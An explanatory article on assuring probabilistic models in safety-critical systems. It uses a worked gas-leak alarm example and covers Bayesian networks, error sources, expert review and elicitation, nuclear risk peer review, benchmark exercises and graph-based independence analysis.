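# Assurance techniques for probabilistic models in safety-critical systems

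## Probabilistic models in safety-critical systems and how they fail

A probabilistic model is a mathematical description that assigns probabilities to states of the world or to outcomes. People build such models for things they cannot observe directly or cannot yet know, such as whether two aircraft on converging courses will collide, whether a feverish patient has sepsis, or whether a pump will last until its next overhaul. Many are part of safety-critical systems, those whose failure can kill, injure or cause serious damage. Assurance is the work of producing justified confidence that such a system is safe enough for a stated use.

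Much of that work is called verification and validation. Verification checks that a system matches its specification, and validation checks that it suits its real-world use. Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson (2019), in *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle*, warn that machine-learning engineers instead use "validation" for the repeated checks that developers make on a model during training.

Both jobs get harder when the output is a probability, because a single outcome cannot show it to be wrong. If a model gives a 32% chance of a gas leak and inspectors find no leak, the model may still be sound, since it should give that result in about 68 of every 100 such cases. To check the 32% figure, someone has to collect many such cases or examine how the model works internally.

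### Five sorts of model

A Bayesian network is a graph of uncertain variables in which each variable has a table or function giving its probability for every state of its parents (the variables with arrows pointing into it). The model's structure is the set of links between variables, and its parameters are the numbers attached to those links. Inference means computing the probability the user wants from the model and some observations.

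The graph reduces the number of probabilities that must be specified. One textbook network for chest disease has eight yes-or-no variables, which can combine in 256 ways, but its tables hold fewer than 36 numbers because each variable's table only has to account for that variable's parents. Mark Douthwaite's doctoral thesis, *The Assurance of Bayesian Networks for Mission Critical Systems* (2018), includes this example and a larger network called ALARM, which its developers built to reduce false alarms on intensive-care wards.

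A Markov model describes a system that moves between states, where the chance of the next state depends only on the present one. A Markov decision process adds a choice of actions. The US Federal Aviation Administration developed the collision-avoidance system ACAS X to succeed TCAS. ACAS X takes its advice to pilots from tables that engineers computed by solving a Markov decision process.

State estimators keep a running estimate of a quantity, such as position, that instruments measure only roughly. The best known is the Kalman filter, which predicts an object's current position, compares the prediction with a new measurement, and shifts the estimate towards the measurement by an amount that depends on how precise each is. The Apollo guidance computer used one to work out the spacecraft's position from sextant sightings.

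A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, which a training program sets from examples. Its last layer can turn the raw score for each possible answer into a number between 0 and 1, so that the numbers add up to 1. Self-driving cars use such networks to label pedestrians, cyclists and other objects in camera images. The arithmetic doesn't guarantee that these probabilities are calibrated, meaning that they match observed frequencies.

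Quantitative risk models are used over longer timescales. Analysts combine the failure rates of parts and the error rates of people to estimate how often an accident will happen. Operators of nuclear power stations use these models to estimate the yearly frequency of damage to the reactor core.

The types of probabilistic model overlap. Douthwaite counts the Kalman filter and the hidden Markov model (a Markov model whose states can only be inferred from noisy observations) as variants of the Bayesian network. A Bayesian network can also use a neural network in place of a variable's probability table. An analysis designed for Bayesian networks therefore often has a counterpart for other types of model, although a table of twelve probabilities is much easier to read than a million weights.

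### A worked example: the gas-leak alarm

Suppose a plant has a gas detector and a computer that shuts the plant down if the probability of a leak is at least 0.30. On any given check, P(leak) = 0.01. The detector sounds for 95% of leaks, so P(alarm given leak) = 0.95. It also sounds in 2% of checks when there is no leak, so P(alarm given no leak) = 0.02. This model is a Bayesian network with two variables and one arrow, which is about as small as one can be.

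Now the alarm sounds. Bayes' rule gives the probability of a leak in the light of that observation:

$$P(\text{leak}\mid\text{alarm}) = \frac{0.95 \times 0.01}{0.95 \times 0.01 + 0.02 \times 0.99} = \frac{0.0095}{0.0293} \approx 0.32$$

In whole numbers, 10,000 checks include 100 leaks, and the detector sounds for 95 of them. It also sounds for 198 of the 9,900 checks without a leak, so 95 of the 293 alarms, or 32%, are real. About two in three alarms are false because leaks are rare, even though the detector is seldom wrong. The plant still shuts down, because the 0.32 probability of a leak is above the 0.30 threshold.

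The threshold of 0.30 reflects a judgement about the losses from wrong decisions and is not part of the model. If a correct decision incurs no loss, shutting down has the lower expected loss once the probability of a leak exceeds F / (F + M), where F is the loss from a needless shutdown and M the loss from a missed leak. A threshold of 0.30 therefore treats a missed leak as about 2.3 times as bad as a needless shutdown. That ratio is low for a plant where gas can explode; at 100 to 1, the threshold would be about 0.01. A threshold of 0.30 suits an example because it is so close to 0.32 that modest faults in the model change what the plant does.

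In *The Use of Bayesian Networks in Critical Applications*, Hawkins and McDermid show the difficulty of acting on a probability threshold alone. Their example is a fire detector with four sensors and invented probabilities, starting from a 10% chance of fire. If every sensor is silent, the chance falls to 0.034%, which they consider probably acceptable as a rate of missed fires. If one sensor sounds, the chance is 11.8%. A system that then concludes there is no fire will be wrong more than one time in ten, and one that turns on the sprinklers will be wrong nearly nine times in ten, so there may be no safe conclusion to draw even if the network is entirely correct.

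Hawkins and McDermid propose to model the decision as well, using a Markov decision process with a hidden state, and to include the option of waiting for another reading. They illustrate this with a standard puzzle in which a tiger is behind one of two doors and a reward is behind the other. The right door is worth +10, the tiger −100, and listening for the tiger −1. At even odds, opening a door is worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 100 = −45, so it is better to listen. For someone with a single move, listening stays better until they are 90% sure where the tiger is. Over a long run, the best policy is to listen until one side has produced two more growls than the other. This holds only if the listener hears correctly 85% of the time. At 65%, the best policy calls for much more listening. The method therefore depends on the accuracy of the sensor model and on the values that the designers assign to each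 outcome. Hawkins and McDermid acknowledge both points, and call building an accurate sensor model difficult but at least achievable.

### Where error enters

A model such as the gas-leak network can go wrong in five places:

- the data behind it
- its structure
- its parameters
- the inference that computes its answers
- its use outside the setting that its builders had in mind

Ashmore and colleagues divide the life of a machine-learned model into data management, model learning, model verification and deployment, and argue that each stage needs its own evidence. Data management, model learning and deployment correspond fairly well to this list.

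The data used in a probabilistic model can be biased. If plant staff log a gas alarm as false whenever they arrive and find no gas, they will count short leaks that disperse within a few minutes as false alarms, and the detector's false-alarm rate will look worse than it is. Another ten years of records collected the same way would not correct this. Estimates from experts have other problems, and Douthwaite mentions frequent contradictions and serious over- and underestimates.

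Structural errors are harder to spot. Let the plant install a second detector with the same error rates as the first, and let both of them sound. If false alarms are independent, P(both given no leak) = 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004, and

$$P(\text{leak}\mid\text{both}) = \frac{0.95^2 \times 0.01}{0.95^2 \times 0.01 + 0.0004 \times 0.99} \approx 0.96$$

But if steam from a nearby pipe can set off both detectors, so that P(both given no leak) is 0.01, the probability of a leak given both alarms falls to 0.48. In 10,000 checks, there are still about 90 true double alarms, but there are 99 false ones instead of the 4 expected if the detectors were independent.

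Each detector still has a false-alarm rate of exactly 2%, so testing them one at a time will not reveal the fault. Watching only the shutdowns will not reveal it either, because 0.96 and 0.48 are both above 0.30 and the plant stops in both cases. The fault shows when someone uses the probability for another purpose, such as ordering an evacuation at 0.90. The model lacks a variable for steam, with arrows to both detectors.

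A model's structure can fail in other ways too. A modeller who sorts a patient's heart rate into low, normal and high loses whatever lies between the categories, but using too many categories can do as much harm because each one then has too few cases behind it. A model that treats each moment separately cannot use the fact that a fire was already growing a minute ago. Reusing one part of a model for several components can also cause errors. Douthwaite imagines a network that monitors the Falcon Heavy rocket, which has three boosters with nine engines each. A model of one engine, copied 27 times, may not cover the conditions that the central booster's engines meet, because that booster climbs higher than the others before it separates. Some different graphs fit any data set equally well, so when a program learns the structure from data, an arrow in the result may look like a cause when it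 is not one.

Errors in the parameters are a simpler cause of failure. If the detector's true false-alarm rate is 3% rather than 2%, the probability of a leak after one alarm is 0.24, and the plant should have kept running. This uncertainty is epistemic, meaning that it comes from lack of knowledge, and more tests of the detector would reduce it. Aleatory uncertainty comes from chance variation in the world, such as whether a working detector gives a false alarm on a particular day. The output 0.32 accounts for aleatory uncertainty but not for epistemic uncertainty. Parameters can also become outdated. Hawkins and McDermid point out that as a sensor degrades, its table stops being valid and the network's belief becomes wrong. They propose adding a variable for the sensor's condition, which shifts the table as readings drift away from predictions.

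Inference can fail even when the model is right. A computer can work out the exact answer for small networks, but this takes too long for large or complicated ones, so many programs estimate the answer by random simulation. If the plant's computer simulates 1,000 checks this way, only about 29 will have an alarm, and 9 or 10 of those will have a leak. An estimate based on so few checks is typically off by about 0.09. In more than a third of runs it falls below 0.30, and the plant keeps running after an alarm that should have stopped it. A bigger simulation fixes this case, but Douthwaite notes that in general the speed at which sampling converges on the true answer depends heavily on the network's structure, so a number of samples that suits one model may be far too small for the next.

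Finally, a sound model can fail because of distribution shift, a difference between the data it was built on and the data it receives in use. Douthwaite gives the example of a fault-diagnosis network for an unmanned aircraft. The network uses failure rates from flight trials. Once the aircraft ages or moves to another climate, its parts fail in different proportions, and the network begins to misdiagnose. The tests it passed before delivery are still valid, but only for the trial conditions.

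### Why tests of the program code miss these faults

Software testers often measure code coverage, the share of a program's lines that their tests execute. The gas-leak program needs only a few lines to multiply, add and divide, and one test runs them all. If 0.02 in its table were changed to 0.03, or the steam were left out, that test would still run every line without a crash or an arithmetic error.

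Douthwaite compares a model to Newton's laws of motion, which give poor predictions for very fast bodies whether the calculation is done on paper or on a supercomputer, because the error is in the laws. Similarly, the faults of a Bayesian network are in the network, whatever program runs it. He also describes two neural networks with identical code and architecture, one trained to recognise faces and the other handwriting. They differ only in their parameters, so a test that measures which lines of code ran cannot distinguish them, let alone distinguish a good network from a bad one.

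Douthwaite's example of a real loss is Schiaparelli, the European Space Agency's Mars lander, which crashed in 2016. He attributes the crash to an over-simple model of the atmospheric dynamics and says the software did exactly what its designers intended. This slightly oversimplifies the crash, because the way the navigation software handled a saturated rotation sensor also contributed. The crash is therefore better evidence that model errors can destroy a vehicle than that the lander's software was free of faults.

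The measurement he cites comes from *DeepXplore* (2017), an early tool for testing neural networks. *DeepXplore* ran ten randomly chosen test inputs through a range of image-recognition and other networks. In every case the ten inputs executed 100% of the lines of Python code, but neuron coverage, the share of a network's neurons that the test inputs activate, never rose above 34%.

Douthwaite reports the result as less than 10% of the "model space", leaving nearly 90% of the model's behaviours unexplored. This contradicts the 34% figure and treats a count of active neurons as a count of behaviours. Later work questioned whether neuron coverage is useful to testers. Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, built a method for generating tests that raise neuron coverage, to examine the common assumption that more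 coverage means better tests. *Excitement Surfeited Turns to Errors* (2022), a survey of the field, states that high coverage does not show a testing method to be effective. Douthwaite's argument still holds, because it needs only the finding that ten inputs covered all the code, which is clearly too few to have tested the network.

The argument applies only to coverage and to tests whose expected answers come from the model itself. If the specification tells the programmer to apply Bayes' rule to 0.01, 0.95 and 0.02, then 0.32 is the correct output and the test passes, even if one of those numbers is wrong. A tester can catch a wrong parameter by comparing the program's outputs with what the inspectors found on site, but that is a statistical test of the model and requires data from the plant.

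### Douthwaite's three types of evidence

Douthwaite wrote his thesis at the University of York under Tim Kelly, in collaboration with the defence company BAE Systems. The work was motivated by a proposed health-monitoring system for an unmanned aircraft, in which a Bayesian network would judge the state of the components and the aircraft would plan its mission accordingly. Existing aviation standards gave no guidance for this. He found that people then used Bayesian networks almost exclusively for decision support or in tightly constrained roles, and he knew of no published case in which one directly performed a safety-critical function. His title uses the term "mission critical", which is broader than "safety-critical" because it includes systems whose failure spoils an operation without hurting anyone.

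Douthwaite borrowed his classification scheme from SHIP, a 1990s European project on the safety of hazardous industrial processes. The scheme groups evidence by what it relies on. Deterministic evidence relies on axioms, logic and proof, and statistical evidence relies on probabilities and data analysis. SHIP called the second category "probabilistic", but Douthwaite renamed it because the models themselves are probabilistic. Qualitative evidence relies on adherence to standards and design codes, and Douthwaite also includes expert judgement and review in this category. He classifies the common techniques as follows.

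| Type of evidence | Techniques |
|---|---|
| Qualitative | Walkthroughs of the model and of the system's architecture; reviews of the knowledge and data behind the model; reviews of the development process and the developers' qualifications |
| Statistical | Confidence intervals and credible intervals (ranges for an uncertain number); tests of fit, such as the chi-squared test; confusion matrices and ROC curves, which compare correct detections with false alarms; cross-validation (repeated tests on data kept out of training); the AIC and BIC scores; test cases that a simulation draws from the model |
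| Deterministic | Analysis of the graph, for example to prove that one variable cannot affect another; AIC and BIC again; sensitivity analysis (measuring how much an output probability changes when a parameter or an observation changes); limits on parameters; robustness tests with deliberate faults or hostile inputs |

Some of Douthwaite's classifications are debatable. AIC and BIC are scores that reward a model for fitting the data and penalise it for having many parameters. They look statistical because they depend on the data, yet Douthwaite lists them under both headings. Robustness tests are an odd fit among the proofs, since injecting fifty faults shows only what happens with those fifty. It is safer to classify each result than the technique that produced it, especially because Douthwaite generally prefers deterministic evidence to statistical, and statistical to qualitative.

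He deliberately keeps his descriptions general. He argues that the field changes so fast that a complete list of techniques would rapidly become obsolete. He also thinks it misleading to fix the exact variant of a technique, or a pass mark, before the developers know their system. Two of his examples show how the choice of technique depends on the system. In a network for the ecology of a river region, nobody has figures for the diversity of the fish population, so expert opinion may be the only evidence. In a network for drug discovery, a learning program has added hidden variables that stand for nothing an expert could name, so a walkthrough would be useless and the developers need statistics and proof. But this flexibility leaves much of the choice to the people doing the assurance, who may have little experience of such models.

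Douthwaite also claims that engineers can adapt many general-purpose techniques to safety. An ordinary sensitivity analysis of the gas-leak network measures how much its output of 0.32 changes when the false-alarm rate changes. A safety version also considers the consequences of the output, in this case whether a shutdown happens. He developed one such adaptation, which ranks the parts of a model by combining their influence with the severity of the harm. He only suggests that ROC curves and cross-validation could be adapted similarly, and he expects a safety-focused ROC analysis to work for neural networks as well as Bayesian ones. In *Safety-Critical Software and Safety-Critical Artificial Intelligence*, Douthwaite and Kelly (2018) likewise describe the concerns behind their approach as broadly applicable to other kinds of AI. The support for these claims is thin so far, consisting of one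 fully developed adaptation and a case study around the ALARM network. Douthwaite acknowledges that there has been no trial in an active development programme.

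## Review by experts

Experts can review a probabilistic model before there is data to test it. They can examine its structure and parameters, check the knowledge it is based on, or judge its outputs for particular cases.

### Walkthroughs, knowledge-base reviews and generated explanations

In a model walkthrough, the developers go through the network piece by piece with someone who knows the subject. For the gas-leak network, a process engineer would start with the variables and their states, and might ask whether a slow seep from a valve counts as a leak, before moving on to the arrows. The engineer also has to think about what is missing, which is harder because nothing in the diagram prompts it. A question such as "What else could set off both detectors at once?" can bring up the steam pipe. It helps if the engineer estimates each parameter before seeing the number in the table, since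 people drift towards a figure they have already seen.

Last, the engineer works through some cases. This step can mislead, because an engineer who forgets how rare leaks are will expect the probability of a leak after one alarm to be far above 32%, and may blame a correct network. It is safer to ask an expert about the parts, such as how often a detector sounds when there is no gas, and to combine the answers using Bayes' rule.

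In a knowledge-base review, the reviewers examine the material that the developers worked from, such as maintenance logs, manuals and interview notes. Douthwaite takes the technique from expert systems, programs that encode a specialist's reasoning. The reviewers look for gaps, for contradictions between experts or between records, and for questions that nobody can answer yet. At the gas plant, they would ask how staff decide that an alarm was false. They would learn that staff log an alarm as false if they find no gas on arrival, which reveals the bias against short leaks. A walkthrough could easily miss this bias, because 2% looks like a reasonable false-alarm rate.

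Software can also turn a network's reasoning on a test case into ordinary language. For the gas-leak network, the text might read, "The probability of a leak rose from 1% to 32% because the detector sounded. It stayed below 50% because leaks are rare." Douthwaite notes that developers can divide these explanations among several experts, who don't have to read the probability tables. But the explanations can only include variables that are in the network. The explanation for the 0.96 after two alarms would be that two detectors agree, which sounds convincing but omits the steam.

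Expert review becomes less practical as a model grows. A yes-or-no variable with ten yes-or-no parents needs a table of 1,024 rows, and a reviewer who spent one minute on each row would need about 17 hours for that variable alone. Experts cannot walk through parts of a model at all if those parts have no clear meaning, such as the learned hidden variables in Douthwaite's drug-discovery network or the weights of a neural network. Reviewers of such models can still examine the training data, and they can judge individual outputs when an expert would know the right answer.

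Where a walkthrough is possible, Douthwaite recommends several independent ones, to reduce the risk that one person's oversight or bias goes unnoticed.

### Tests for a network built from opinion alone

Developers often ask the experts who supplied a model whether they agree with it. Pitchforth and Mengersen (2013), in *A proposed validation framework for expert elicited Bayesian Networks*, consider this necessary but insufficient, since experts rarely disagree with their own judgement. They encountered the problem while working with experts from Australia's customs and border service to build a network that models how long arriving passengers spend at the country's airports. Their framework borrows seven kinds of validity from psychometrics, where researchers also measure things that nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence. They apply these to a network's structure, the way it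 divides variables into states, its parameters and its overall behaviour. The questions in the table adapt their tests to the gas-leak network.

| Kind of validity | What the reviewer checks | A question for the gas-leak network |
|---|---|---|
| Nomological | The model fits into an established body of knowledge | Does published work on gas detection treat leaks and alarms in this way? |
| Face | The model looks right to experts | Would a detector engineer who had no part in the network accept a false-alarm rate of 2%? |
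| Content | The model has all the relevant factors and states, and only those | Where are steam, and a detector that is switched off for repair? |
| Concurrent | Parts shared with a related model behave identically | If the plant's ventilation model includes the same detector, does it also use 0.95 and 0.02? |
| Convergent | The model resembles models of similar systems | How does it compare with a network for ammonia leaks at a cold store? |
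| Discriminant | The model differs from models of other systems | Can an engineer pick it out from versions with altered arrows or numbers? |
| Predictive | The model behaves as the real system does | If false alarms never happened, would the probability of a leak after an alarm be 1? |

Pitchforth and Mengersen check nomological validity first, because a map of the literature shows which other models are worth comparing, and predictive validity last. Some of their checks are very simple. For example, a variable with the states "above twelve people" and "below twelve people" fails one of them because it has no state for exactly twelve.

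The last question in the table is an extreme-conditions test, in which the reviewer sets an input to a value that makes the right answer obvious. In the airport network, if no passengers arrive, the probability that the airport processes none must be 1. The two-detector network without steam also passes this kind of test, because its probability of a leak goes to 1 when false alarms never happen. Only the content question has a good chance of revealing the missing steam, and only if the person answering knows about the pipe.

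Comparisons between models are weaker evidence than they look, because two networks that use a false-alarm rate from the same handbook will agree on that rate even if the handbook is wrong. When there are no data, Pitchforth and Mengersen allow a test of predictive validity against another hypothetical model, which can reveal a contradiction but cannot show that either model predicts anything. They set no pass marks and describe validity as accumulating over many tests. They present the framework as a starting point and had not yet applied it in full to the airport network.

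### Eliciting probabilities and scoring the experts

Elicitation is the process of getting numbers from experts. The analyst first defines the quantity so that everyone answers the same question. The analyst often asks for a frequency, which people find easier to think about than a probability: "In 1,000 checks with no gas present, how many times would this detector sound?" The expert then gives a best estimate and a range, commonly as three values that the expert thinks have a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of being too high. Afterwards, the analyst shows the expert what the answers imply and asks for the reasoning behind them.

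What experts know about the decision can distort their answers. Rae, Alexander and McDermid (2014), in *Fixing the Cracks in the Crystal Ball*, describe the classic case as a risk estimate that people pull towards the acceptable side of a target. The gas-leak network is very vulnerable to this because, after one alarm, the plant shuts down if the false-alarm rate is 2.2% but keeps running if it is 2.3%. If an expert is tired of needless shutdowns and knows about the 0.30 threshold, even a slight bias in their estimate could change the decision. The analyst should therefore ask for the rate without mentioning the threshold.

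Experts differ in how well they estimate uncertain quantities, and Roger Cooke's classical model measures the difference. Alongside the questions of interest, each expert answers "seed" questions from the same field, whose answers the analyst knows but the expert does not. For each question, the expert gives a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile. These values divide the possible answers into four intervals, which should contain the truth 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. With 20 seed questions, the expected counts for a perfectly calibrated expert are 1, 9, 9 and 1.

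If *s* stands for the observed shares and *p* for the expected ones, the mismatch is

$$I(s,p) = \sum_{i=1}^{4} s_i \ln\frac{s_i}{p_i}$$

If the expert is calibrated, 2*n* times this quantity roughly follows a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom, where *n* is the number of questions. The calibration score is the probability that a calibrated expert would show a mismatch at least as large as the observed one. An expert with counts of 2, 8, 8 and 2 scores about 0.62. An overconfident expert whose ranges are too narrow, with counts of 5, 5, 5 and 5, scores about 0.0001.

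An expert could score well on calibration by giving very wide ranges, so the analyst also computes an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges. An expert's weight is the product of the two scores, and an expert whose calibration falls below a cut-off gets no weight. The analyst then averages the experts' distributions using these weights. Calibration affects the weights more than information does, because calibration scores can vary by a factor of thousands while information scores vary much less.

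Testing whether the weights help on new questions requires the true answers to those questions, which are seldom available. Researchers instead compute the weights from some of the seed questions and test them on the rest. Abigail Colson and Roger Cooke (2017), in *Cross Validation for the Classical Model of Structured Expert Judgment*, did this for 33 studies. On a measure that combines calibration and information, the weighted average beat a plain average in 26 of them. However, the weighted average was less well calibrated than the plain one on the held-out questions, and scored higher because its ranges were much narrower. It isn't clear that narrower ranges justify worse calibration in a safety decision. The test also doesn't show whether skill on seed questions carries over to events much rarer than any that could serve as a seed question.

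### Peer review of nuclear risk models

Nuclear power has the most developed system of peer review for probabilistic models. The industry calls its quantitative risk models probabilistic risk assessments. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers and the American Nuclear Society publish a joint standard for them, the ASME/ANS standard. It divides an assessment into elements, such as the events that can start an accident, the sequences that follow, the failure of safety systems, human error and the data, and lists requirements for each. The requirements specify what the analysts must cover and largely leave the choice of method to them. Many requirements are graded, and the higher grades require more realism and more plant-specific data.

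Regulatory Guide 1.200 explains how the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses the standard. An operator that wants to justify a change on grounds of risk, such as a longer limit on how long a pump can be out of service, must first show that its assessment is good enough to support the request. Under Revision 3 of the guide, issued in December 2020, the usual way is a peer review. A team that had no part in the assessment compares it with the standard and records each shortfall as a finding. The operator then corrects the problem or explains why it does not affect the decision. If the analysts later adopt a new method, the affected part needs another review, but a routine data update does not require one. Revision 3 endorses the 2009 edition of the standard, with qualifications. The two societies published a newer edition in 2022.

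Rae and colleagues found that most of the 2008 edition's requirements could apply outside the nuclear industry, and that it focused mainly on documentation detailed enough for an expert to review. Experts must still judge whether an assessment meets the requirements. The standard makes that judgement more systematic and harder to skip, but its quality still depends on the reviewers.

Expert review can reveal bias in a model's inputs. The Lewis Committee examined WASH-1400, the 1975 US reactor safety study, and reported "a pervasive regulatory influence in the choice of uncertain parameters". Where the evidence left room for choice, the analysts' choices reflected the regulator's position. This would be hard to detect by checking the arithmetic, since each value may be defensible on its own.

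### Benchmark exercises between teams

One way to test expert modelling is to have several teams analyse the same plant and compare their results. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre coordinated such an exercise on major chemical hazards between 1988 and 1990. *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002) summarises a second exercise, ASSURANCE, which ran from 1998 to 2001.

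Seven teams from six European countries analysed the same ammonia store, which had a refrigerated tank holding 15,000 tonnes at −33 °C, ten pressurised tanks of 100 tonnes each, and connections for ships, lorries and a pipeline. All the teams had the same documents, and the organisers circulated the answers to every question and agreed common assumptions with the teams. The organisers also invented a denser population around the site than the real one, partly because the estimates would have differed even more at very low levels of risk.

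The teams still differed widely on how often accidents would happen and how bad they would be. Rae and colleagues reviewed published reports of the European exercises and found that estimates for the same event differed by up to six orders of magnitude (a factor of a million), and that differences of more than three orders of magnitude were common.

Lauridsen and colleagues attribute part of the spread to what they call operational uncertainty, which comes from the analysts' professional backgrounds and their choices of database, method and boundary. Even analysts using the same computer code have often reached significantly different results. The report also describes an earlier exercise on system reliability, in which each team's stated margin of error was much narrower than the spread between the teams' best estimates. The teams were overconfident, like the expert with counts of 5, 5,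 5 and 5.

Teams that ranked accident scenarios by probability produced similar rankings, even though their frequency estimates differed greatly. Teams that ranked them by how severe the consequences could be, without using probabilities, sometimes reached completely different conclusions. So when analysts share an approach, expert models look more dependable for choosing which hazard to reduce first than for showing that a risk is below a limit.

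A Dutch exercise found much less spread. Ale, Golbach and colleagues (2002), in *Benchmark risk analysis models*, compared five sets of tools on an imaginary plant and asked the participants to follow the "coloured books", the national guidelines for such analyses. The results fell mostly within one order of magnitude, and differed most where the guidelines were least settled. Shared rules therefore seem to make teams agree without making them right, because everyone who takes a failure rate from the same book will share any error in it.

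In the Dutch exercise, every participant departed from the guidelines somewhere, because of software, convenience or principle. Ale and colleagues did not expect the authorities who receive such analyses in practice to be able to detect these departures.

### Research on the validity of risk assessments

Benchmarks are indirect evidence, since nobody knows the true accident rate of the ammonia store. Direct evidence is scarce because forty years without an accident hardly tests a prediction of one in a million years. Comparing predicted with observed rates is practical only for more frequent events. In *Validity and validation of safety-related quantitative risk analysis*, Goerlandt, Khakzad and Reniers (2017) reviewed theories of what makes such an analysis valid, proposed ways to check validity, and the evidence that the analyses suit their purposes. They note that industry uses these analyses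 widely but that there is much less academic research on their validity.

Rae and colleagues searched for evidence on three claims in favour of quantitative risk assessment. They reject the claim that its overall risk figures are accurate enough to base decisions on, because different teams using the method get very different answers. They consider it plausible but untested that the method improves safety more cost-effectively than similar work without numbers. They accept the third claim, that it does some good, but think this is too weak to justify the expense. Some criticism of the method is also poorly supported. They traced one published claim, that fault trees often underestimate risk by many orders of magnitude, to a hypothetical remark in a doctoral thesis.

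The verdict on accuracy is strongest for chemical plants whose analysts choose their own methods. Rae and colleagues write that they found no study contradicting the benchmarks, but the Dutch exercise comes close to doing so, at least for teams working under common rules. An estimate within a factor of ten is good enough for some decisions. In a 1990 US study of five reactors, the estimated risk of an early death for two of them was a tenth of the target, so an error of less than tenfold would not have changed the conclusion. Terje Aven's book *Quantitative Risk Assessment* (2011) concludes from three case studies that risk assessments do not in general meet the criteria for reliability and validity, but that some do, depending on their aim and on how the analyst interprets risk.

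Researchers do not routinely validate the safety models they publish. In *The State of the Practice in Validation of Model-Based Safety Analysis*, Sadeghi and Goerlandt (2021) sampled 151 articles published in *Safety Science* from 2010 to 2019. They found no link between whether researchers tried to validate a model and the industry, country, type of model or stage of the system's life, so the lack of validation is not confined to one part of the field. Sadeghi's thesis, *Validation in Risk and Hazard Analysis in Safety-Critical Industries*, which also covers industrial practice, concludes that validation is uncommon among researchers and that practitioners struggle with it because they lack clear guidance.

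Rae and colleagues offer a checklist of 78 flaws, sorted into levels by how badly each undermines an assessment. An assessment reaches a level only if it has none of the flaws listed at the levels below.

| Level | State of the assessment | Examples of flaws at this level |
|---|---|---|
| One: unrepeatable | The record is too incomplete for anyone to judge the work | The report does not describe the system's boundary or its methods |
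| Two: invalid | Errors in the analysis swamp the uncertainty that it is meant to measure | The analysts left out human error, software or maintenance |
| Three: valid but inaccurate | The errors are about as large as that uncertainty | The analysts wrongly assumed that failures were independent |
| Four: accurate but challengeable | Competent people can still disagree | Experts dispute how far the data can be extrapolated |

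A fifth level, free of all systematic uncertainty, is an ideal that no assessment can reach. Because the levels are checked in order, a reviewer who finds a Level One flaw can stop and send the report back.

All but two of the flaws on the list were reported in at least one of nine published peer reviews, whose subjects range from a biohazard laboratory to the Space Shuttle. The people who compiled the list had seen the other two in their own work. This shows that the flaws are real, but it is weaker evidence that the list is complete, because the compilers added an entry whenever a review reported something new, and a flaw that reviewers never notice would not appear.

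The levels also do not always match the damage a flaw causes. A false assumption of independence is a Level Three flaw, which should distort a result without dominating it. Yet the most extreme figure the authors had seen, a failure probability of 10⁻⁷² for a mechanical containment system, arose because the analysts assumed that twelve bolts would fail independently. Multiplying twelve one-in-a-million chances gives exactly that figure, but one bad batch of bolts would make it meaningless.

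Reviewers can disagree about how good an assessment is. When several experts reviewed a US assessment of gluten in food, one thought the record inadequate and reported mainly Level One flaws, while another was already debating the science and reported mainly Level Four flaws. Rae and colleagues found only limited evidence on how well expert review works, even though most standards depend on it.

### Adapting review to safety

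A hazard-led review starts from a harmful outcome and works back to the errors that could cause it, whereas a general review treats every part of a model alike. If the gas plant keeps running during a leak, the network's leak probability may have been too low, so the reviewers concentrate on whether the false-alarm rate is too high or the leak rate too low. If the network can also trigger an evacuation at 0.90, a needless evacuation is another harm, and the reviewers also need to look for reasons why two alarms might overstate the danger. One such reason is the steam, which a review concerned only with shutdowns could reasonably overlook.

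This approach depends on a good list of hazards. Rae and colleagues cite a study that compared the hazard analyses of several chemical plants with their later accident and incident records and found significant gaps. The analysts had been best at identifying physical failures and worst at identifying management and design problems. Checklists help to find forgotten outcomes but may miss how they could come about, so the people who operate and maintain the plant should also take part.

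Reviewers' independence matters more when a mistake in the model can kill people. Pitchforth and Mengersen suggest dividing the available experts into one group that builds the network and another that reviews it. If there are too few experts for that, different experts can supply different parts, or each can reconsider the answers as a rival would. In *Using occurrence data to map the elements*, MacKinnon and colleagues (2022) used reviewers from outside the project to check a model of ship collisions in congested waterways. However, outside reviewers may not have independent knowledge, because two engineers who trained at the same plant may both have learnt to ignore the same warning sign, such as escaping steam.

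Finally, the analysts should record disagreements between experts. Suppose one expert puts the detector's false-alarm rate at 2% and another at 3%. The first figure gives a leak probability of 0.32 after an alarm, which is high enough to shut the plant down, and the second gives 0.24, which is not. Their average, 2.5%, gives 0.28, and the plant keeps running. If the report contains only the average, readers won't know that one expert's figure would have stopped the plant, or that a test of the detector could settle the matter. Rae and colleagues commend two food-safety reviews in which the experts openly debated the quality and relevance of particular studies, and add that they had to look outside system safety to find such examples. Douthwaite would not let an expert's opinion alone settle any question about a highly critical part of a system.

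## Analysis of a model's structure and parameters

Analysts can use a Bayesian network's graph to prove which parts of the network affect an answer. They can also compute how far each parameter has to move before a decision changes. Even if experts disagree about a detector's false-alarm rate, for example, analysts can calculate the consequences of any given rate. These analyses need no data from the plant, but they cannot show that the graph or the parameter values are correct.

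### Reading independence off the graph

Two variables in a Bayesian network can be dependent only if they are connected by an open path of arrows, which may point either way. A path is closed if any variable in the middle of it blocks it. If the arrows run straight through a middle variable, or both point away from it, the variable blocks the path only when it has been observed. If both arrows point into it, it blocks the path unless it or one of its descendants (the variables further along the arrows) has been observed. When every path between two variables is closed, they are d-separated, which means they are independent given the observed variables, whatever numbers the network's probability tables contain.

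In the two-detector network with steam, arrows run from the leak and from the steam to each detector. Before the operators have a reading from either detector, the paths between leak and steam are closed, so learning that steam has escaped does not change the probability of a leak. Once a detector sounds, the path through it opens. Learning that steam has escaped then lowers the probability of a leak, because steam could also have caused the alarm.

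The same test works for the numbers in a variable's table. The analyst gives the variable an imaginary extra parent, which stands for an uncertain number in the table, and checks whether that parent is d-separated from the answer. Suppose the plant's network also includes the cost of lost production, which depends on the leak and has a table of guessed numbers. The computer never observes this cost before it decides on a shutdown, so the path from the imaginary parent to the leak is closed. This proves that no error in the cost table can alter the leak probability. *Making Sensitivity Analysis Computationally Efficient* (Kjærulff and van der Gaag, 2013) describes using a check of this kind to restrict the numerical analysis to the parameters that can affect the answer.

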